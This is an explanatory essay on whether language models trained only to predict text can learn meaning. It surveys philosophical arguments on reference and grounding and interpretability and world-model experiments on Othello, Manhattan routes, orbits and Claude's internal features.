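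Other evidence is less direct. Today's chatbots easily answer questions about bears and sticks, but most of them have also learned from images and from people's ratings of their replies, so they don't test learning from form alone. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test came mostly in small talk, where Bender and Koller expected the octopus to succeed, so it doesn't refute their prediction either.

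They expected O to fail because people constantly have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a predictor can also learn general patterns and apply them to new messages. O was also limited to overhearing two people, whereas a language model can be trained on survival guides.

Bender and Koller also predict failures outside conversation. They say that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and that a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos couldn't count the jumping dogs in a picture. They admit that such a test is unfair, but say that this is their point, because the training data lacks what the test requires.

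Bender and Koller give a parallel example with computer code. A model is trained on every Java program on GitHub, without seeing any of them run, and must then predict what a program will output. Critics pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these tests only if its designers had equipped it to recognise them. This requirement seems too strict, because a model that must predict the number after "add(2, 3) should equal" can lower its log loss by working out what the code does, even if nothing identifies the line as a test.

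### Learning which sentences follow from which

Ordinary text may contain similar clues, because people usually say what they believe and avoid saying what their listeners already know. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used these habits to recover one part of meaning, entailment, from probabilities alone. A sentence *entails* another if the second is true whenever the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the reverse.

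They start with very simple speakers, who choose at random among the sentences they believe and may also stop at any point. Suppose a third of speakers have no cat, a third have one and a third have two, and that these are their only options:

| Speaker's cats | What the speaker may say or do next |
|---|---|
| None | "I have no cat", or stop |
| One | "I have a cat", or stop |
| Two | "I have a cat", "I have two cats", or stop |

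Only an owner of two cats can say "I have two cats". The texts "I have two cats. I have a cat." and "I have two cats. I have two cats." each have probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. "I have a cat. I have two cats." also has probability 1/27, but "I have a cat. I have a cat." has probability 13/108, more than three times as much, because owners of one cat can say it too.

In general, for these speakers, x entails y exactly when x followed by y is as likely as x said twice. Someone who knew no English could apply this test if they had the exact probabilities.

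Real speakers don't choose at random, so Merrill and colleagues also consider speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. For these speakers, the test becomes

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\ \text{end})}=\frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\ \text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The right side compares repeating y with stopping. Repetition tells the listener nothing, so this ratio measures how willing people are to say y for no purpose. If x entails y, then saying y after x is equally pointless, and the left side has the same value.

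The theorem needed a later correction, because the two sides can also be equal when y almost contradicts x. The test also requires extremely accurate probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that, to test four-word sentences, getting these probabilities by counting sentences in a text would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Testing ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many.

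A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but low log loss doesn't guarantee that the test will work. People rarely say the same sentence twice in a row, so a model can badly misestimate the probability of such repetitions with almost no effect on its loss. In an artificial language with seven sentences and speakers who behaved as the theory assumes, a simple model's probabilities could be used to detect entailment better than chance.

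### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with sentence pairs that people had labelled. They scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the equation's right side from the logarithm of its left side. According to the theory, entailing pairs should score about zero and other pairs higher.

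The scores separated the two kinds of pair better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction. On all four general collections of sentences, entailing pairs scored higher. The pattern broadly held when the researchers left out contradictions. Better predictors separated the pairs more clearly, and one model improved during training. But the original direction worked better for sentences that differed in "and" or "or".

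The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. The researchers looked for sentences that were already implied by the five before them. They found at least two or three per thousand in books and Wikipedia, and almost 19 per thousand in a collection of news articles. Speakers who behaved as the theory assumes would produce at most about one in every 20,000 sentences. Many of the sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and others were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained that the oysters were watery and salty, then added, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

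Speakers might also repeat themselves in case the listener misses something. But a version of the test designed to cancel out this effect still worked only in the flipped direction. Merrill and colleagues think explanations account for the flip better. The details about the oysters make the conclusion easier to take in, so a writer is more likely to state it after giving them. The researchers haven't explained why "and" and "or" behave differently, and they acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the result.

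These results are evidence that prediction teaches a model something about meaning. But the researchers needed human labels to learn whether higher or lower scores indicated entailment, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could identify entailment from the probabilities alone. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a system could learn that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without connecting "cat" to any animal.

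### Could the same text be about something else?

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) argues that a system can never learn what words mean from text alone. Nissani imagines a human and an intelligent ant whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. They could still have the same number of concepts, and therefore of words, and each word could have the same probability in any given context in both languages. Since spelling is arbitrary, the words could even look the same. A model trained on the human's text would then have no way to tell whether a word stood for the human's concept or the ant's.

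A smaller case shows how this could happen. Suppose we can learn from text only which of the words "north", "south", "east" and "west" are opposites and which are neighbours. Eight ways of matching the four words to the real directions fit the text. If someone points north and says "north", two ways remain, because east and west could still be swapped. If they also point east and say "east", only one remains.

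Real text contains far more about directions, and any alternative meaning would also have to fit what people write about maps, weather and the sun. Nissani argues that a complete alternative is possible, however unlikely, but he doesn't show that one exists for any human language.

If the human and the ant both speak as Grice's account says, the theorem implies that their sentences have the same entailments, apart from the near-contradictions. So even if the ambiguity exists, the model could learn which statements follow from which in both languages, though it couldn't tell from the text alone whether those statements were about the human's world or the ant's.

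The best reply is that a word can refer to one thing and not another even if the speaker can't tell the two apart. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On Twin Earth, everything looks as it does here, but the liquid in the rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets said the same things about "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Similarly, the fact that a model's training text came from humans and not from ants can affect what its words refer to, whether or not the model can detect the difference.

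### Borrowing reference from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with a simpler contrast. Some ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has just read the same false sentence in a short article, sends it in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. (It was Kurt Gödel who proved this.)

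Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. But when Luke uses the name, it still refers to Peano, because he learned it from an article by people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Likewise, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can refer to elms by relying on people who can. If a model learns "Peano" from the same article, its word may also refer to Peano, because the words in its training text have a history of use that connects them to the world.

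This claim is about the model's words, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't say they have proved it. For it to be true, the model would have to belong to the community of speakers in the relevant sense, which might require intending to use words as others do. They think this intention could be slight and implicit, as in a young child, and leave open whether a model has it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the words a language model produces don't mean anything. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal, when everyone else can see a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false even though a cricket bat is stuck there, so her intention to talk about the animal must help determine what she said. If a model writes the same sentence without any intention, nothing determines which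 kind of bat it means. If the user regenerates the model's next sentence, the bat might have wings in one version and a handle in the other. A model playing 20 questions has the same problem if it hasn't chosen an object.

This shows that some outputs may have no single meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that all of them are meaningless, because they argue that intentions are also needed to fix the ordinary meanings of words. For example, a speaker's intention decides whether "boot" is the British word for part of a car or the Canadian word for footwear. They accept that people can learn true things from a model's output. Their disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen therefore depends largely on whether anything in a model can fix meaning as an intention does.

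### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning, though no such machine can exist. Even "postage stamp" seems to get its meaning mostly from other concepts. A stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. We would still call it a stamp if people paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, so the word's meaning can't be a list of the things it refers to.

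*Conceptual role theory* holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text is a good source of information about these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. On this view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" even though he doesn't know what coconuts look like, just as people used the word "water" meaningfully before they knew water's chemical formula.

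The theory works best for words like "stamp", because people define stamps by what they are for. It's less convincing for "cinnamon", since someone who knew every cinnamon recipe but had never smelled or tasted the spice would seem to be missing the main part of the word's meaning. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference as one part of a concept's role that matters for some words and not for others. They also say that researchers must examine a model's internal states to find out which roles it has learned, because its training data can't show this.

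### Grounding in the senses

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that relations between words aren't enough to learn what they mean. He imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unknown symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, but he thinks no one could learn a first language this way. Some words need *grounding*, a connection to what they are about. Harnad proposed that we ground words such as "horse" by learning to recognise horses by sight, and then use those words to define others. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he thought the problem could be solved, and that his solution combined symbols with neural networks.

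Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A person who has grounded those words through experience could in principle learn the rest by reading. ChatGPT, he argues, has grounded none, so it can explain a new word to a user but can't understand the explanation. He admits he is surprised by how well it performs anyway. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models get around the problem without solving it, because people have already put meaning into the text they learn from.

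The relations between words can reveal more than the dictionary example suggests. Piantadosi and Hill cite a program that learned to translate between languages by matching the patterns among their words, without any experience of the world or a list of which words corresponded. This is similar to Harnad's second-language case. Bender and Koller conclude that if such programs become accurate enough, translation may not require understanding.

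Harnad's first-language case is harder because there is no known language to match, but a few links to the world may be enough, as with the compass. Piantadosi and Hill also cite research in which models trained on text needed only a few grounded examples to align their concepts with the real ones. If Harnad is right that understanding needs grounding, a model already trained on a great deal of text might need much less of it than a child does.

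### The blind speaker

Mahoney thinks words can teach anything a judge can test in words. He accepts that nobody can learn to swim, recognise a face or identify a new smell from words alone, but he sees no way to test these abilities in words. If he is right, a system's lack of grounding might never show in conversation.

Someone could ask his blind speaker, who has heard that the sky is blue, a harder question about colour, such as whether a tangerine looks more like a carrot or a lime. She can answer by remembering that tangerines and carrots are both orange. Text contains enough clues to work out many such comparisons. A study cited by Piantadosi and Hill found that a model trained only on text had recovered the main structure of how colours relate to one another, including which are similar.

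Some questions seem to require a mental picture, such as "Lay a capital D on its flat side and hang a J below it. What does it look like?" Most sighted people would picture an umbrella. Someone who knew the shapes of letters and umbrellas only from descriptions could reach the same answer by reasoning, though it would take more work.

In one sense, Mahoney's claim is almost certainly true. The answer to any typed question is also text, so anyone who knows the answer could tell the learner, even if nobody has written it down yet. But the claim is only about what the learner can say, so it doesn't show that the learner understands.

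The blind speaker shows that a person can use a word well without having perceived what it refers to. She can refer to red things, reason about them and notice when someone describes them wrongly. But she has touched, heard and smelled the world, and many of the words people use to explain colour to her refer to things she has experienced. A model trained only on text has not perceived what any of its words refer to.

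Mandelkern and Linzen's imaginary character Izzy is a closer comparison. He has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that his words refer to the world outside. But Izzy has a human brain, and we naturally assume he wants to get out. That assumption may be part of why we think he means what he writes, and we can't simply assume the same of a language model.

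## Does predicting text well require a model of what produced it?

A real predictor can't store Block's table, so it must compute most of its replies rather than look them up. Some people think this requires a model of the world and of the people who write about it, because nothing else would predict text well enough. Others think the predictor can learn only word statistics, because training rewards only the right next token. Both sides infer what happens inside the network from its training goal. Researchers have also looked inside networks directly and found more than word statistics, though often less than a full model of the world.

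### Two arguments from the task

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the first view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict what people write could match people but perhaps never surpass them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People write what they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he argued that a predictor could deduce all of these from text. He said it could then predict what someone wiser than any real person would say, though he expected this to work only up to a point.

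Suppose a family chat mentions that the spare key is under the mat. Later someone writes, "Mum moved the key to the shed after Sam left, so when he gets home he'll look under the". The next word is almost certainly "mat". A predictor that tracks where the key is and where Sam thinks it is will get this right. It will also predict correctly for other objects and hiding places that never appeared together in its training text.

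*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) suggests how training could pick up such structure. Many passages in a large body of text are alike except in one respect. "The glass fell on the stone floor" and "The glass fell on the cushion" tend to continue differently, while the colour of the glass makes no difference. A network that adjusts to many such comparisons learns which circumstances matter, much as an experimenter does by changing one thing at a time. But the people who wrote the text chose what to vary, so text is a weaker source than an experiment. For example, stories that mention an umbrella are more likely to mention wet streets later, even though umbrellas don't make streets wet. Pietsch accepts that the learned structure will match the world only if the training text is suitable.

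In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. He too used the example of products followed by their prime factors. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, so a model has to anticipate the outcome to predict the text. An essay may have taken its author days to write, but a model must predict each token in a fixed number of steps.

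In Yudkowsky's simplest example, someone asked to make up words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Anyone can say "mongo", but a mind that gave it a 20 per cent chance in advance, based on the earlier words and everything the speaker had ever posted, would have to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker. Its log loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with 16.6 bits for a predictor that gave 100,000 words equal probability. Such a mind could also play the speaker without resembling them, as an actress can play a clumsy person without being clumsy. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it would be surprising if language models thought as people do.

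In this example, however, if nothing the speaker has written hints at "mongo", the word's true probability given the text is tiny, and even a perfect predictor has a high loss on it. Passing as human is easier than predicting the speaker's word, because the machine can make up its own.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and several readers objected. A task's difficulty depends on how well it has to be done. One reader pointed out that people also face a prediction task, since they have to anticipate what their eyes will see. Doing that well enough to get by as a typical person is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but the comparison changes the standard as well as the task. In the comments, Yudkowsky defended the more modest claim that the training goal still rewards improvement beyond human ability. This is correct, and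 it means that a predictor's potential gains from learning aren't limited by the fact that humans wrote the training text.

### From useful to learned

Both arguments are about what would help a predictor. We can conclude that a trained network has a model of writers and their world only if training finds whatever would help. It might not, because the network may be too small, training may get stuck on a worse solution, or a cruder method may predict almost as well.

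*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show how well a crude method can do. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of possible positions.

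Vafa and colleagues also proved that, in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that predicts exactly will follow the rules perfectly. Prediction is exact in this sense if, after every legal sequence of tokens, the model gives a probability above zero to all the legal next tokens and to no others. Such a model can produce every legal sequence and nothing else, because a sequence is legal only if each of its steps is. But a table listing the legal tokens after every sequence would also satisfy the theorem, so even exact prediction doesn't show what mechanism produces it.

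Sutskever's claim was about predicting "well enough", and real models may not have reached that point. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". This is consistent with his earlier argument, but it suggests that models had not yet learned everything that would help them predict text.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

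The opposite argument starts from how simple the training goal is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote the ethicist David Leslie, who says that language models stitch strings of symbols together according to how often they occur together, and so lack the basic capacities for meaning. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple goal can produce complicated means. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships.

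The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that training a system to predict doesn't rule out thought. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. He adds that, according to an increasingly influential theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. If training by prediction ruled out thought, that theory would imply that people can't think either.

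Alexander also describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. In text with lines of a fixed width, the next token is a line break if the next word won't fit. Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by rotating one such curve against another. Training rewarded Claude only for predicting the right token, and it learned to count characters in order to do that.

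The same goal can even produce different mechanisms in one network at different times. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an example called *grokking*. The network first memorises its training examples. After a long period with no apparent progress, it suddenly starts to get new examples right, and its internal complexity usually falls. Its score on the training examples is high before and after this change, so you can't tell from that score which method it is using.

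These replies show that a simple goal doesn't imply simple processing, but not that any particular language model thinks, and defenders of the "just prediction" view still have some good points. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin, in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), agrees that "next-token predictor" accurately describes a base model, and objects only when people treat it as a complete account. One of his reasons is that a finished product can do much more than its model alone. With access to genetics databases, one model scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored at most 0.44. A defender can fairly answer that much of this improvement came from the databases.

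Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models memorise some passages word for word and use statistics of short word sequences. Training rewards an internal state only if it helps predict tokens, so a network may track only as much of the world as it needs to predict them. Experiments on small networks can test this, because researchers know exactly what produced the text.

### A board inside the network

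The best-known experiments use the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. In work first released in 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, without giving them a board or the rules. Each game is a sequence of at most 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player put a disc.

The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the contents of each square from the network's internal states. It succeeded, so the states contained that information. But a network can contain information it doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the states to represent a board with a disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that the network had an *internal model*, since the states represented the board and helped produce the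 moves.

The training games affect how complete the model is. Vafa and colleagues tested two of these networks, one trained on tournament games and one on artificial games. Both had done well on next-move tests and probes. But when two openings led to the same board, the tournament network usually treated them as if different moves were possible afterwards. When it was forced to continue after unexpected moves, it failed immediately, while the other network still played almost perfectly.

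In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello networks use the state of the board when learning a new task. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled examples and examined how it labelled the rest. A network that uses the board state should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other types of network, Othello training raised the first score and lowered the second.

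The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained some of the networks further to draw the board, these networks often got it wrong but still got the legal moves right. This fits the defenders' point about the limits of the goal, because a network that can reprocess the whole list of moves at every step has little need to store differences that will matter only later.

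These results are compatible with those of the editing experiment. That experiment tested which internal states drive a network's predictions, while the labelling experiments tested what a network relies on when it learns something new. The experiments also used different networks. Vafa and colleagues cite another analysis of an Othello network that found many separate rules of thumb inside it and no single coherent model.

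### A map of Manhattan

In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text gave a start and a destination, then the turns between them. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between the points where real taxi rides began and ended. For another, they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic before finding the shortest routes. They trained a third on random walks.

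All three models almost always chose a legal next turn. The first found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places it hadn't seen together. A probe could identify the current intersection from that model's internal states in 91 per cent of cases.

The researchers then tried two harder tests. In one, two routes reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so the network should have allowed the same turns afterwards. In the other, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, much as a closed road forces a driver to go another way.

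| Training routes | Treats two ways to the same point alike | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-route networks were trained on few examples of a car off its best route, so a few detours put them in positions that their training text hardly covered. A judge can do the same to a chatbot by asking questions that people seldom write down.

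Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors couldn't explain the result. They concluded that the network's model of the city was incoherent.

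This conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the network's internal states and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Intervening on those states showed that the network used the map to navigate. Its faulty routes came from the processes that track its position on the map and guide it from there, so faulty routes alone don't show that the map is wrong.

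*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares training goals using the random-walk data. All the transformers scored 100 per cent on the test of legal next turns, but the one also trained to predict its own next internal state produced a more sensible reconstructed map. Networks with the same next-token score can therefore behave quite differently, though the reconstruction doesn't show whether the extra goal improved the map or the navigation.

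### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet and the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

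"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For one group of simulated galaxies, the search produced cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Five groups gave five different laws, none of which made physical sense. A program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

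Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it learned only an imprecise map of space. Without accurate distances, it couldn't work out a force that depends on distance.

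Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training data so that the transformers would learn to tolerate small errors. These transformers fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted a transformer to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit and learned to calculate forces instead.

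Both kinds of network learned to predict the next position, but the mechanism they learned depended on the length of their memory. This supports the claim that the goal of prediction doesn't determine the mechanism, and shows that a predictor can find the causes behind its data under the right conditions. However, the researchers already knew Newton's law and could choose a design that suited it, and nobody has a similar law for what people say.

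### Plans and rules of thumb

Language models are much harder to study, because nobody can write down the world that produced their training text. One method, *circuit tracing*, identifies patterns of activity inside a network that each correspond to a recognisable concept. It then follows how these patterns, called *features*, affect one another. Keller and Eisenmann report that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas, and these led to "Austin". A model that had memorised the answer would not have needed the middle step.

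The same research found that when the model writes rhyming verse, it picks out possible rhymes before it writes the first word of a line. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for tokens that come much later. Training probably rewards this because the words in the middle of a line depend on the rhyme the poet is aiming for.

Language models also use simpler methods. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues that found a "bag of heuristics" behind a language model's arithmetic. To add 27 and 36, for example, one rule might indicate that the answer is in the sixties and another that it ends in 3. Together they give 63, though neither carries out the addition taught at school. Such rules reflect real facts about numbers, so they capture more than which tokens occur together, but a collection of them may not cover every case.

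Probes can also find information about truth. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that read the middle layers of the small model Llama-3-8B and distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. The model therefore contains information that could separate "true" from "often written", at least for simple statements. Without an editing experiment, we can't say how much the model uses it.

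Sutskever's argument was mostly about modelling people, and the evidence that language models do this comes mainly from their behaviour. In a standard test of what children know about other minds, someone sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the child must say what this person believes is in it. One study used 40 new false-belief tasks, written so that the model couldn't have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But in another study, researchers made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still said that the person would believe it contained chocolate. Many such errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out that anyone can see into a transparent bag. In those cases, the models may have lacked a fact about bags, not the idea that people can have false beliefs. Both models are now several years old.

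A model can also solve a problem correctly without keeping a consistent record of it. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 logic puzzles about the seating of three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two incomplete puzzles had different clues that left exactly the same seatings possible, it treated them as equivalent only 21 per cent of the time.

### Three kinds of understanding

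Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to divide understanding into three tiers. They start from a common view in philosophy that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the many ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under different descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge and described its own orange towers and cables.

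*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts with facts, such as Michael Jordan with basketball, and keeping track of those facts as they change. *Principled understanding* means replacing a collection of facts with a compact rule that explains them, as in grokking, when a model goes from memorising to generalising.

The evidence is strongest for the first tier. Researchers have found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the bridge experiment shows that at least one of them affects what the model says. But the experiment forced that feature far beyond its normal range, so it reveals little about how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversation. A sceptic can also object that a state may track the bridge without being about it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that training selected the state because of what it does, so it has a function that it can perform correctly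 or incorrectly.

Evidence for the second tier is strong in small worlds such as Othello and Manhattan, and weaker in language models, where it comes from examples like Dallas and Austin. The third tier has the most mixed support. Some networks discover compact rules, but the orbit network predicted almost perfectly without finding the law of gravity, and a bag of heuristics can do arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz expect all these mechanisms to exist side by side in one model. On their view, we should ask which mechanism a model is using for a particular task, and the answer may change from one question to the next.

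The findings about Claude are less direct evidence about next-token prediction than those about the Othello, taxi and orbit networks. Those networks were trained only to predict, whereas Claude was also trained as an assistant, and the version in which the bridge feature was found could process images.

### A bet against the model

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes a definition of understanding that doesn't require looking inside a model. The definition is based on the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that wins money whatever happens.

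Suppose we ask a model how likely a claim is and treat its answer as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. If the model gives 0.7 to "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" and 0.5 to "The Danube is not longer than the Rhine", a trader who knows nothing about rivers can sell it both tickets for 1.2. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.2, or 0.1 per ticket.

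Asking the same question in two ways gives another opportunity. If the model's answers are p₁ and p₂, the trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one. The guaranteed profits per ticket are

$$\frac{|p(\text{claim})+p(\text{not claim})-1|}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{2}$$

Dragonevskiy defines a model as understanding a set of claims to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines at most k related claims can guarantee a profit above ε per ticket. With k = 2, the trader can use a claim and its negation. With k = 3, the trader can also use chains such as "A is longer than B, B is longer than C, so A is longer than C". Checking every combination is infeasible in general, so in Dragonevskiy's view people and machines can only understand to some degree.

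The definition is based on the idea that knowing what a word means is knowing what follows from it. Dragonevskiy treats consistency as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because a model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and so is a thorough believer in a flat earth. Dragonevskiy leaves aside how words connect to the world.

The tests used four small chat-tuned models and simple claims about capitals, rivers, mountains and ages. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 minimum Dragonevskiy had set in advance for continuing the project. Between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, the average profit ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals, but the median profit against it was over 0.4 on the heights of mountains and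 the lengths of rivers. In a further check, this model was nearly certain of almost every answer. Its consistency therefore partly reflects unwarranted confidence, because a model that always assigns probability 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation can't lose to this trader, even if it is always wrong.

### Why log loss doesn't enforce consistency

Dragonevskiy also proved that a perfect next-token predictor can fail the test. Suppose two people each wrote half of the training text. One always says that a certain claim is true, and the other always says it is false. Each also has a typical style, so that a question in style 1 comes from the first author's text with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ measures how strongly style and author go together. In style 2, the probability is (1 − ρ)/2. The predictor with the lowest possible log loss must use this evidence:

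$$q(\text{true}\mid\text{style 1})=\frac{1+\rho}{2},\qquad q(\text{true}\mid\text{style 2})=\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.6, it says "true" 80 per cent of the time in one style and 20 per cent in the other.

A trader who sells it one ticket at 0.80 and buys the same ticket back at 0.20 gains 0.60, whether the claim is true or false.

More data or a bigger network can't remove this inconsistency, because the predictor is already perfect. Log loss scores each answer in its own context and doesn't compare answers to the same question across contexts. Training that forced both answers to 50 per cent would raise the log loss on this text by 0.28 bits per answer.

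Consistency can be trained separately. Dragonevskiy added a penalty equal to the trader's profit and a reward for accurate probabilities on known facts. In a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, the average profit between formats fell to 0.04, compared with 0.12 after ordinary training on the same facts, and accuracy on new facts was about the same. Without the reward for accurate probabilities, half the runs ended in consistent but useless answers.

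### Copying people who disagree

Dragonevskiy accepts that the theorem doesn't show that the perfect predictor reasons badly. Style is evidence about who wrote a text. A problem arises when someone uses the predictor to answer questions, because the style of a question then depends on the person asking and carries no information about whether the claim is true.

The same problem arises in a Turing test. Suppose the human contestant is equally likely to be either author, and each gives the same opinion however the judge words her question. Contestants will then say "true" half the time in both styles. A machine that copies the recorded text will say it 80 per cent of the time in one style. In that style, the total variation distance between the machine's answers and the contestants' is 0.3, so the best possible judge can tell which is the machine 65 per cent of the time. A machine that ignored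 the judge's style on this question would answer more consistently and more like the human contestants.

If the machine has written like one author so far in a conversation, it should go on to give that author's opinion. In another conversation, it may imitate another author and give the opposite opinion. A trader who could bet against it in both conversations would profit, but he could also profit by betting against two people who disagree.

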